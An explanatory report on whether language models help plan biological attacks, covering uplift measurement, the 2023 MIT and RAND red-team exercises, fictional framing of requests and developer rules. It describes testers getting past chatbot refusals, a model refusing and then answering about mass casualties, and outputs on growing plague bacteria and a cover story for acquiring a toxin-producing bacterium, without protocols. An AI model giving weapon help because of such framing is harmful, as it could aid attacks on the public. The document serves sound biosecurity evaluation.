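# Language models and biological threat work: what tests with fictional scenarios and named pathogens show

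## What would a language model have to add to make a biological attack more likely?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans in ordinary language. That text includes a lot of biology, and much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help people prevent disease or cause it. A biological attack is the deliberate use of a pathogen (a disease-causing organism, such as a virus or bacterium) or a toxin to do harm. Specialists call the pathogen or toxin the agent.

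Since 2023, academic groups, think tanks, government institutes and AI companies have tested whether language models could help someone plan or carry out a biological attack. Much of the public discussion has focused on what the models wrote, such as the name of a dangerous pathogen or an account of how an attack might go. Whether such text makes an attack more likely depends on what is stopping a would-be attacker, what they could find without the model, and how many people want to try.

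### The stages of an attack

A biological attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, produce it and plan its use. Choosing an agent mostly requires reading. Obtaining it depends on money, suppliers and the controls those suppliers apply. Producing it is laboratory work that depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and seldom write down. Planning its use involves logistics and secrecy. A language model produces text, so it is most directly relevant to the reading and planning. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

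A biological attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, considers a plan with seven steps and gives each an even chance of success. The chance that all seven succeed is about 0.8 percent. If a model made one step certain, the overall chance would double to about 1.6 percent. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person's odds remain extremely low even with help on some steps.

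If a model raised the chance of success at every step from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of completing the chain would rise to about 21 percent. The calculation also assumes that each step is tried only once, independently of the others, whereas a patient person can repeat a failed step. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a model helps at one stage or at many. Righetti (2025) interviewed biology and biosecurity experts about this for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, and many of them denied that any single technical step blocks every attempt today. They described several imperfect layers of defence. Removing one layer raises the risk somewhat, and removing several can raise it by much more than the sum of the separate effects.

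A good plan is necessary but far from sufficient. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. They expect carrying out an attack, including the laboratory work, to be harder than the planning they studied.

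### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is the usual term for how much better people do a task with a language model than without it. The baseline is what the same people could do without the model, usually with only internet access. A person can't do the same task for the first time twice, so a trial normally compares a group that has the model with a similar group that doesn't.

An invented example shows why the baseline matters. A hundred volunteers with internet access try to answer a set of questions about a dangerous agent, and 60 succeed. Another hundred have the internet and a language model, and again 60 succeed. The uplift is zero because the volunteers without the model found the same facts on public web pages, even though anyone who read only the model's fluent, specific answers would have been alarmed. If 75 had succeeded with the model, the uplift would have been 15 percentage points,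 or a factor of 1.25.

Companies often answer alarming examples by pointing out that the information is already public. That reply has some force, but it doesn't establish zero uplift, because a public fact can still be hard to find or combine with others. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, contrasts asking a chatbot with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise accepts that such information is already online, but adds that novices can find it and see how it applies faster with a model than through searches alone. A trial that counted only correct answers would miss this difference in speed. In the invented example, both groups might have got 60 successes, even if the group with the model needed an afternoon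 and the other group a week.

Uplift also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the volunteers could already have downloaded an older model that got 75 of them to the right answers, and a new model does the same. The new model adds 15 points over the internet alone but nothing over the older model. Developers choose different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, measures help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses existing open-weight models, those whose files anyone can download and run, as its baseline and judges Beam's own contribution to biological-weapons capability immaterial. Both choices are defensible. A fixed baseline captures all the change since 2021, while a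 moving one isolates what a single release adds. With a moving baseline, however, a long series of small additions can each look immaterial and still amount to a large change.

Organizations use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND researchers use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI seldom uses the term and has applied it to improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human user. Measured uplift can also be negative, when a model wastes people's time or misleads them, even though the everyday sense of the word implies improvement.

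### Who might gain

Novices, people with little or no laboratory training in biology, have the most to learn from a model but are badly placed to use its help. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. For a similar reason, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review, that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices. They can ask more exact questions and have some chance of noticing a wrong answer.

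Chan and colleagues expect a language model to give specialists speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting in their own field, and to help scientists from neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge. A modest improvement for a trained biologist could matter more than a large one for a novice, because the biologist may already have been much closer to success.

Well-resourced groups are better able than a lone person to act on information, because they can buy equipment and divide the work among people with different skills. States may gain relatively little, since their programmes can already call on experts, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a small gain could have large effects when combined with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. They also single out insiders, who have legitimate access to a laboratory and can get round verification and monitoring whatever safeguards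 a chatbot has.

Much testing concentrates on people with limited training because there are so many of them. Righetti roughly estimates that there are 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. If the share of those 20 million graduates who could make a virus rose by ten percentage points, there would be two million more capable people, far more than all the doctorate-holders, though almost none of them would want to make one.

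In OpenAI's 2025 threshold, "novice" means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a trial of people who have never worked in a laboratory doesn't test that threshold directly.

### Why past attempts failed, and why there were so few

History gives some support to the idea that knowledge has been a bottleneck. Seth Donoughe, a research scientist at SecureBio, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that lack of access to the right expertise was a major reason why people who tried to make biological weapons did not succeed. Mouton and colleagues cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempt to use a bacterial toxin failed, in their account, because the group did not understand the bacterium. Money was evidently not the obstacle: Righetti puts the cult's spending on weapons of mass destruction at around 60 million dollars in today's terms. (The cult's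 deadly attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 used sarin, which is a chemical.)

"Lack of expertise" can mean a lack of facts or a lack of practical skill, and how far this case applies to language models depends on which the cult was missing. A model might have helped if the cult needed facts that a good reference source could have supplied, but written answers would have helped less if it lacked laboratory experience and the ability to see why an experiment had failed.

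The failures should be weighed against how rarely terrorists have attempted biological attacks. Mouton and colleagues cite the Global Terrorism Database, which records 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. That is about 0.017 percent, or one attack in 5,800; their RAND report misprints the share as 0.0001 percent. The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, or about nine in total, and the median death toll was zero.

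One explanation for the low count is that few people want to attack in this way, and the same person seldom has both the motive and the skill. Transformer notes that the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Righetti reports that the absence of epidemic terrorism is most commonly explained by its technical difficulty, which is also part of the reason people rarely attempt it. If attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, a model that teaches biology changes little. If difficulty has been putting people off, a useful model could raise both the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the historical count would then be a poor guide to the future.

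Righetti's risk model shows how attempts can be very rare even if AI makes people considerably more capable. For each type of person, he multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. He includes only individuals and groups of up to five, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps with operational planning. He assumes that the rate of attempts among those graduates also doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year. The yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15 percent (90 percent range 0.02 to 1.4 percent) to about 1 percent (0.15 to 13 percent). The two ranges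 overlap, and the ten-point increase is assumed rather than measured. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. These figures are too uncertain to serve as forecasts.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have looked for uplift by reading transcripts, scoring attack plans, setting exam questions and running laboratory trials.

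*Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (SFist, April 2026) summarised a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described detailed chatbot answers that touched on several stages of an attack. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. An expert's alarm deserves attention, particularly when the output surprised him, but a transcript of a chatbot's answers can't settle the dispute for either side because it has no comparison group.

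Scoring attack plans makes it possible to compare people who have a language model with people who don't. In RAND's red-team exercise, for instance, researchers played attackers and wrote plans with or without a model, and other experts rated how feasible the plans were. The exercise rated only written plans, so it did not test whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

Exam questions are cheaper and easier to repeat than tests with human users. The model usually answers a fixed set of questions by itself, and researchers mark its answers against a key and sometimes compare its score with those of human experts. Such a test can show whether the model has useful knowledge, but not whether anyone would use that knowledge well.

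Laboratory trials address this question most directly, because people do physical work with real biological material and either finish the task or don't. These trials are slow and expensive, and many have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists one laboratory study with eight participants and another with ten, compared with 100 in a written test by OpenAI. The ten-person study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), reports that it was too small to yield statistically significant results and that earlier work had mostly tested hypothetical attack scenarios or general protocols.

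Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from these designs, and want evaluators to measure separately how people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. Even the best laboratory trial has to use a harmless stand-in for the real task. Hindustan Times notes that an experimenter who built parts of a real weapon instead would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

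## What did the first tests in 2023 get models to say?

The first evidence came from transcripts, because they are the easiest evidence to collect. About half a year after ChatGPT's public release, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* what three small groups of students had obtained from chatbots in an hour. Four months later, RAND published preliminary findings from a much larger exercise. The familiar summary that models would discuss an invented attack and name dangerous pathogens but would not explain how to make a weapon comes from those findings.

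### An hour in a classroom

The students were taking a course called Safeguarding the Future at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had no relevant technical background in the life sciences, and people with graduate training in science did not take part. But the students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, so they probably had a better idea of what to ask than someone new to the subject.

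Soice and colleagues divided the students and instructors into three groups of three or four. Each group shared one computer and could use GPT-4 (for up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open-source models. The groups had 60 minutes to get the chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. They then reported what they had found and how much effort it had taken.

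Together, the groups got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, all already well known to specialists. Two came up in every group, and the other two in one group each. The groups also got general explanations of how scientists produce such viruses, references to published laboratory protocols, information about suppliers and the checks they apply, and suggestions for someone who lacks laboratory skills. At least one group got information about evading suppliers' checks.

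The chatbots did not write out laboratory instructions, partly because the students ran out of time before asking to be taken through a protocol. Soice and colleagues argue that the students hardly needed to ask, because the published protocols are already so detailed. If they are right, whether a model leads someone to the right protocol matters more than whether it writes out the steps. But someone who has a protocol may still be unable to follow it, and the paper accepts that the laboratory methods were beyond the students' skill.

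No one scored the chatbots' answers for accuracy. The researchers later judged that the chatbots had picked the same pathogens and protocols an expert would have. They also noticed that the chatbots had left out a technical requirement for making one of the four pathogens, which a reader with no knowledge of biology could not have spotted.

The exercise also had no control group. The students could use search engines on their own devices during the hour, and no group used search engines alone, so the exercise can't show how much of the information was easier to get from a chatbot than from a web search. The methods section describes the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments" and states that the paper is based on the groups' own reports. The only replication was that three groups worked independently.

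The paper's conclusions go well beyond what its methods can support. Soice and colleagues predict in the abstract that language models will make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible as soon as someone credibly identifies such agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that the pathogens they considered accessible were unlikely to cause one even if someone released them on purpose. They attribute the chatbots' failure mainly to gaps in public knowledge about which agents would work, and only secondarily to the limits of the models or their safeguards, but they can't establish this from an hour of questions with no laboratory work.

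The exercise better supports a narrower claim, that the chatbots of mid-2023 would readily give non-scientists several kinds of sensitive information. Most of the answers came without a refusal. This was a reasonable basis for the paper's call for outside experts to evaluate new models before release. Soice and colleagues also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data. They estimated that these made up less than 1 percent of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They also wanted every company that makes custom DNA to screen its orders.

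### RAND's red-team exercise

RAND wanted to go beyond this kind of evidence, so its researchers used a comparison group and scored the plans. Mouton and colleagues distinguish "anecdotal" evaluations, in which researchers look for examples of troubling outputs, from systematic ones, in which they try to measure the risk.

The researchers began with four vignettes, invented scenarios that set out an attacker's aims, the location, the target population and the available resources. The attackers were

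- a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe,
- a radical domestic terrorist group that wanted to draw attention to its cause,
- a terrorist faction that hoped to destabilise a region for the benefit of its political allies, and
- a private military company that was trying to create conditions favourable to an adversary's conventional military campaign.

Twelve teams of three people, which RAND called red cells, played the attackers. Three cells worked on each vignette. One had only the internet, another had the internet and a model that the report calls LLM A, and the third had the internet and LLM B. RAND randomly assigned the cells to vignettes and forms of access. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task, for a maximum of 240 person-hours per cell, compared with three or four person-hours for an MIT group.

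RAND suggested that each cell include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. The cells also received a two-page introduction to working with an AI assistant, with guidance on getting past refusals. They had more help than a novice alone with a chatbot, but their members were not practised attackers, and some knew little about earlier biological plots or why they had failed.

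Three more cells worked on one of the vignettes with help from a model. Two had members with operational experience but little background in biology or language models. Members of the third knew language models very well but had no biological or operational experience. In all, 45 researchers took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that also helped design the exercise.

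All the cells could use only English-language sources, and none could use the dark web or printed material. A real attacker would not face these limits. The ban on print may also have favoured the cells with a model, since a model trained on textbooks could provide material that the internet-only cells were not allowed to look up.

Mouton and colleagues do not name the two models, which date from the summer of 2023. They explain that they were interested in language models in general and did not want single examples to mislead readers about a particular product's risk. This was fair to the companies, but it means that outsiders can't repeat the test on the same systems or say how much newer models have advanced.

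### The preliminary findings and the press

RAND published a preliminary report on October 16, 2023, before it had any comparison of the attack plans. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the models had not generated explicit instructions for creating a biological weapon, but they had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack, including guidance on choosing and acquiring an agent. The wiki also keeps a partial copy of RAND's web page, where the abstract is more guarded. It describes the models' text as concerning and leaves its operational impact to future research.

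The next day, the RAND newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) gave two examples. In one, the red team had asked about obtaining and distributing specimens infected with the bacterium that causes plague. In the other, it had asked for a cover story that might help it acquire the bacterium that causes botulism. According to the newsletter, it remained to be seen whether existing models posed a new level of threat beyond the harmful information already online.

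These findings were anecdotal by RAND's own definition. They were a few outputs from the chat logs, and nothing showed whether the cells with only internet access had found the same things. The exercise had not yet established whether the models could help someone plan an attack.

The coverage left out much of this caution. Fast Company Middle East's article, *Report warns AI could usher in a new era of bioweapons*, had a headline far more alarming than anything RAND had found, and it mentioned RAND's "open question" only in its second half. It also changed RAND's reassuring finding that the models gave no explicit weapon instructions during the tests into a claim that AI alone wasn't likely to provide step-by-step instructions. That is a prediction about AI in general, and the preliminary report had no evidence for it.

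Impakter, an online magazine, kept more of the qualifications. It reported that the findings did not yet give a full picture of the real-world impact, and that RAND's final report had yet to establish whether the chatbots' guidance added to the risk from information already online. But it described one of the tests as concerning "a fictional plague", although the disease was real and only the scenario was fictional. A reader could easily have concluded that the chatbot had speculated about an imaginary organism, when it had given information about real pathogens.

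A different mistake appeared in *AIs could help plan biological attacks research finds*, on the website of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology. The article opened with the claim that chatbots could advise people on hiding the true purpose of buying "anthrax, smallpox and plague bacteria". This combined two separate outputs into an answer more dangerous than either. The cover story concerned the bacterium that causes botulism, while the names of the other agents came from a discussion of mass casualties. The article also listed smallpox among the bacteria, although a virus causes it.

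Some critics thought RAND had been too alarming. DailyAI reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the preliminary report of oversimplifying what it takes to create a biological weapon. He thought a model might save an attacker a little time compared with a search engine, but the attacker would still need to know how to do the difficult laboratory work. RAND's exercise covered only planning, though saving time on planning could still matter.

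On October 30, two weeks after the preliminary report appeared, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. According to Mouton and colleagues, the order required companies to test their most advanced systems to ensure people could not use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons.

### Four outputs from the chat logs

RAND published its final report in January 2024, by which time Mouton and colleagues had reviewed all the chat logs. They describe four outputs that they considered among the more problematic. The table shows the type of information in each and why they judged it to be already public.

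| Subject | Class of information | Grounds for calling it public |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties | Names of possible agents and their relative chances of success; a general assessment of feasibility, time, cost and obstacles; factors affecting the death toll | A list of agents and public information on plague from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| Growing the plague bacterium | Simple instructions, with a short explanation of each step | Protocols online and in academic journals |
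| Botulinum toxin | Advantages and drawbacks of different delivery methods; possible equipment; a cover story for obtaining the bacterium | A CDC page on botulism |
| Drones | Ways to get round flight restrictions in a large American city | A general statement that the internet and popular media contain the same information |

In a longer conversation about how to produce the plague bacterium, the model gave instructions for growing it, which is one part of production. This doesn't fit the summary that the models named agents but gave no production instructions. The instructions also took less effort to obtain than the discussion of mass casualties, which the model had at first refused to have.

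The excerpt that RAND prints from this conversation is dated September 22, 2023, more than three weeks before the preliminary report came out. So the model had already given the instructions when RAND announced that it had seen no explicit instructions for creating a weapon. The final report doesn't discuss the discrepancy. The researchers may not have read that part of the logs by October, or they may have thought that growing a bacterium was too far from making a finished weapon to count. That second reading is defensible, but under it the October statement means only that no model supplied a full set of instructions for a weapon. Many readers will have wrongly taken it to mean that the models gave no information about production at all.

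The output also doesn't prove that the model could have taught someone to produce the agent. Mouton and colleagues call the instructions simple, and they don't report that anyone tested them or checked whether they were complete. They found an apparent error in the drone output, where the model seems to have confused small commercial drones with military aircraft. Its fluent text on the other subjects may have contained mistakes too.

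These four examples also don't show how often the models produced such material, because the researchers chose them for being among the worst. Eleven cells had access to a model for up to seven weeks, but the report doesn't give the number of conversations they held or the share of answers that were troubling.

### "Unfortunate" and "harmful"

Mouton and colleagues call all four outputs "unfortunate", meaning that they are potentially problematic or contain inappropriate material. They call none of them "harmful", a term they use for outputs that could substantially increase the risk a malicious actor poses. A reader can therefore recognise an unfortunate output from its text, but judging whether an output is harmful also requires knowing how much risk the actor would pose without it.

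If a model repeats a government agency's public list of dangerous agents to someone who has said he wants to kill people, the answer is unfortunate, because no one wants a product to respond to such a person in that way. It is unlikely to be harmful in RAND's sense, because he could have found the list in a minute. A correct solution to a problem that no published source explained might well be harmful, however dry and technical it looked.

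The difficult cases lie between these two, where a model gathers public but scattered or specialised material and puts it into plain language. Mouton and colleagues say in a footnote that they were looking for "useful information not otherwise readily accessible", so how these cases are judged depends largely on what "readily" means. Their evidence on growing the plague bacterium is a Google Scholar search, which shows that relevant academic papers exist but not that a person without training could find the right one and understand it.

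Mouton and colleagues point out that the CDC's list covers all but one of the agents the model named in its mass-casualty output. But the model also assessed obstacles and costs, which a list of names doesn't cover. Mouton and colleagues write that the outputs "generally mirror" what is online, and they don't describe any systematic, point-by-point comparison of the outputs with web pages.

The MIT and RAND teams disagreed mainly about how to interpret such material. Both got models to name agents and then give more practical help, and both accepted that most of the underlying information was public. Soice and colleagues at MIT were alarmed because people with no training in biology had got it in an hour, in a form they could follow, while RAND was reassured because it was also available elsewhere. Neither team measured how long comparable novices would have needed to collect it with a search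 engine, which would have helped settle the disagreement.

RAND had firmer support for its verdict than the text's public availability. The cells with a model did not write significantly better plans than the cells without one, and the researchers saw no output that gave the cells with a model critical information and a meaningful advantage. This argument depends on how well a comparison of so few plans could detect an advantage, not on whether a particular fact was easy to find.

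*Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, RAND's newsletter of January 25, 2024, put the result more strongly than the report did. It said that existing models could generate troubling content but were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The report says that, within the limits of the method, the researchers found no substantial advantage over the internet alone. Mouton and colleagues add that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". One of their cells also said that its model saved time, which is a form of help even if everything the model offered was already in the literature.

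In October the newsletter gave the impression that the models might be dangerous, and in January that they were not. The conversations RAND quotes had all taken place by the end of September. The new evidence in January was the comparison of the plans, which applied to models that were already several months old. DailyAI reported the result under the subheading "We're OK for now". RAND researchers later held similar conversations with three models from 2024 and stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

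## What does a fictional frame change?

RAND wrote in its newsletter of October 17, 2023 that its red teams had examined language models "across various fictional scenarios". The fiction was in the roles that RAND gave its human testers, who then asked the models about real pathogens. The phrase could be misread to mean that someone had asked a chatbot for a story about an attack and received one.

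### Three things the phrase can mean

A fictional scenario can be a vignette, like the four that RAND gave its cells. The cells decided what to type, so they could copy the whole vignette into the chat or leave it out and ask a plain factual question. Researchers use vignettes because they can't recruit real attackers, and because experts can judge a plan's feasibility only if they know what the planners had to work with.

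The phrase can also describe a request to the model. A user might ask for a scene in a thriller, give the model a character to play, or present a question as purely hypothetical. This fictional frame may affect whether the model answers and what the answer contains.

The pathogen in a fictional scenario may also be fictional. Nobody can obtain an organism that doesn't exist, so a description of one can't be used as a plan, though it may still contain true statements about real viruses or bacteria. People who run public-health exercises sometimes invent a disease so that participants can't rely on what they already know about a real one.

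Any of these can occur without the others, as RAND's combination of invented vignettes and real agents shows.

In RAND's report, Mouton and colleagues add to the ambiguity by using "scenario" for the four vignettes and later for the four conversations that produced troubling outputs. They don't say which vignette any of the conversations belonged to, so each vignette didn't necessarily lead to one of the outputs.

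A reader also can't tell whether the cells used fictional frames. Mouton and colleagues print excerpts from the four conversations, but they altered the prompts to hide the cells' methods, a sensible precaution in a public report. In the conversation about mass casualties, for example, the model first refused and later answered, and the published version doesn't show whether the cell told it a story or did something else in between. Even the full prompts wouldn't show the effect of framing, because RAND chose these conversations for their outputs and didn't ask the model the same questions with and without a frame.

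### A true statement in a story is still true

American films and television programmes often use telephone numbers that begin with 555, because viewers could ring a real number they heard a character read out, just as they could ring one printed in a directory. A story can include a phone call without giving a working number.

A correct laboratory protocol is as useful to a reader in a novel as it is in a journal. Fiction can work without one. A thriller can have a scientist disappear into a secret laboratory for a month and come out with a virus. Readers need to know that she succeeded and how it affected her, but hardly any of them would notice if the laboratory details were wrong. Hypothetical questions don't change technical information either, since a true statement about a real bacterium remains true when the question begins with "suppose".

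A fictional frame can still change which statements a model produces. It might lead the model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse, or to leave out details the story doesn't need. It might also make the answer less accurate, because details in a story only have to be plausible. A novice would then also have to separate the correct parts from the invented ones. Some of these effects would raise risk and others would lower it, so the overall effect can't be known without measuring it.

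The frame is also poor evidence of who is asking. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a certain question means harm. If those people are as likely as everyone else to mention that they are writing a novel, the odds among people who mention one are still one in 100,000. If they mention a novel ten times as often as other people, because they expect a plain request to fail, the odds rise to about one in 10,000. Almost everyone who gives this explanation is still harmless, but it raises the odds of harmful intent instead of lowering them as intended.

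### What RAND's cells said about refusals

Mouton and colleagues give no count of refusals, but they read the chat logs and interviewed the cells. The two models behaved differently. LLM A declined many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. Most of its cells complained about the refusals, particularly on biology questions but also on some operational tasks.

One cell found LLM A hard to use even as a research assistant and used Google instead. Another was annoyed that the model would not be specific about operational weaknesses when the information was "all public online". A third found the model fairly useful but still used Google to confirm its answers. None of the three described a source that an attacker would clearly prefer to a search engine.

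LLM B discussed a biological attack more readily, and three of its four red cells were broadly pleased with its answers, though one of the three said it had to do more fact-checking the longer it used the model. The fourth cell found the answers inconsistent and thought LLM B might even have slowed it down. Allowing for the time spent checking, the model perhaps made no difference overall to that cell. LLM B also tended to give useful material in small pieces. Some cells eventually got past refusals, but this also took time.

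A model's willingness to answer is a poor measure of how much it helps. Users who are refused know to look elsewhere, but they may put a confident wrong answer into their plan. One LLM B cell reported that it had got the information it needed, but the experts gave its plan the lowest score of the twelve red-cell plans. Mouton and colleagues suggest that LLM B may have supplied wrong information that the cells failed to check, but they say they don't have enough evidence to explain its results.

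These accounts also affect the reading of RAND's main result. The LLM A cells did much of their research on the internet, so it isn't surprising that their plans scored about the same as those of the internet-only cells. The similarity may reflect LLM A's safeguards more than any lack of knowledge in the model. That hardly matters for judging whether the product was dangerous as sold in the summer of 2023, but it means the result may not predict how much help a model with equal knowledge and weaker safeguards would give. Unlike some later trials, RAND's exercise included no model with its safeguards removed.

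Comparing LLM A with LLM B also cannot show what effect refusals have, because the models differed in more than their safeguards and different people used them, with only four red cells per model.

### How to measure the effect of a frame

To test what a fictional frame changes, a researcher would write each request in two versions, one plain and one framed, that ask for exactly the same information. Models can give different answers to the same words, so the researcher would send each version many times, each time in a new conversation. Experts would then score the answers without knowing which version had produced them. To keep the experts from recognising the framed answers, someone would first have to copy the technical statements out of the stories and into neutral lists.

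The experts would need to score refusal, accuracy and usefulness separately. They would record whether the model refused fully, partly or not at all, check its technical statements against reliable sources, and judge whether the answer gave a person anything beyond the internet baseline.

An invented example shows why one score isn't enough. A researcher sends a model both versions of 200 requests, each only once for simplicity.

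| | Plain version | Framed version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 200 | 200 |
| Requests answered | 80 | 120 |
| Accurate answers | 60 | 78 |
| Accurate share of the answers | 75% | 65% |

With the fictional frame, the model answered more requests, but a smaller share of its answers were accurate. This could happen without the frame making any answer worse. Suppose the model answered the same 80 requests in both versions and got the same 60 right. The fall in accuracy then comes entirely from the 40 requests it answered only in the framed version, of which it got 18 right, or 45 percent. In that case, the frame led the model to answer more questions that it was less able to handle, and the user got 18 more accurate answers along with 22 more wrong ones.

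The usefulness score determines whether those 18 answers matter. If they all appear on the first page of a web search, the frame has reduced refusals without giving the user any uplift. But a single answer could solve a problem that had been holding the user back, and an average over 200 requests might not show it.

The design needs another control, because a framed request is usually longer than a plain one and contains more context. A third version with an equally long, nonfictional introduction would show whether the story itself made the difference. The researcher would also have to decide how sensitive the questions should be. Harmless questions are safer and could show whether a story makes technical answers less accurate, but they could show little about refusals because a model has no reason to refuse them. To study refusals, the researcher would need questions that a model sometimes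 declines, and would probably have to publish totals and keep the prompts private, much as RAND did.

In the two 2023 exercises, the MIT students and RAND's cells asked the models their own questions. Neither exercise compared matched requests with and without a fictional frame, or scored refusal, accuracy and usefulness separately. The exercises therefore can't support the claim that fiction draws dangerous information out of a model, or the claim that an answer is harmless because the scenario was fictional.

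### What developers' rules allow

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring whether models follow such rules, describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles focused on being helpful, honest and harmless, while OpenAI maintains a long specification with detailed guidelines. OpenAI's guidelines are specific enough to show what it wants a fictional frame to change.

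Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should not give detailed, actionable steps for creating, obtaining, magnifying or deploying a biological weapon, even in fiction. The only exception lets the model transform text that the user has supplied, for instance by translating it, as long as it doesn't add or correct anything dangerous. OpenAI reasons that a translation adds very little risk because the user already has the text, which is an argument about uplift over a baseline. OpenAI explicitly rules out any other exception based on context, including one for informational or historical purposes. The rule doesn't mention novels, but a novel would be another exception based on context. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a hypothetical question about a biological threat, and the approved response is a flat refusal.

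OpenAI has different rules for gore and erotica. It lets a model write extreme gore or erotica in appropriate contexts, including artistic ones. The difference makes sense because the setting helps determine whether a violent scene is acceptable, whereas weapon instructions are dangerous because of the information they contain, which a reader can take out of the story and use.

Much dual-use information falls between these two cases, and the wording of a request for it can matter. OpenAI allows neutral facts about subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses, but not step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could increase the risk. For example, a model may confirm that a named virus is on the US government's list of regulated agents. For less serious harms, a model may give or refuse much the same information depending on the user's purpose. It should list common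 shoplifting methods for a shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft, but refuse someone who wants to get away with it. OpenAI concedes that this is "not ideal", because the shopkeeper's list could also help a thief, but it considers the alternative impractical.

Stated intent can also work against the user. OpenAI tells its models to refuse to help someone who reveals an illicit purpose, even with information the models would give in another context. So a model can refuse even ordinary facts to a user who says they want to make a biological weapon, but it can't give detailed instructions for making one, even to a user who states a good reason. This is sensible because anyone can state a good reason and the model can't check it.

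In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that users and developers can change many defaults, such as tone, but cannot override its hard safety rules. A company that builds a fiction-writing app on an OpenAI model therefore can't switch off the rule on weapon instructions. OpenAI also restricts the form of fiction for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its models should refuse to take part in violent immersive roleplay with these users. This restriction applies whether or not the roleplay contains technical information.

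The information-hazard rule described here comes from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's specification. OpenAI updated the specification in December 2025 and again on August 18, 2026. Its summaries of those updates list no change to the rule, but both updates included minor edits that OpenAI did not specify.

Published rules are evidence of what a developer intends, but a model may not follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the specification. Training can lag behind a new rule, and a model may behave differently in situations that its training didn't cover, which could include an unusual fictional frame. OpenAI has released tests for compliance with the specification, but a compliance score can't replace the paired experiment, because a model can break a rule with an answer that is wrong or useless.

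### The cost of refusing too much

A developer could reduce the risk from fictional frames by having its models refuse any request that mentions a dangerous disease, but it would also turn away many people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI instructs its models to refuse only when the rules require it, and it marks several needless refusals in its examples as violations.

The trade-off can be put in a simple form. Let *p* be the share of people asking a question who mean harm, *d* the amount by which the answer raises such a person's chance of causing that harm, *H* the size of the harm and *b* the benefit of the answer to everyone else. Refusing is worthwhile, on average, if

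*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

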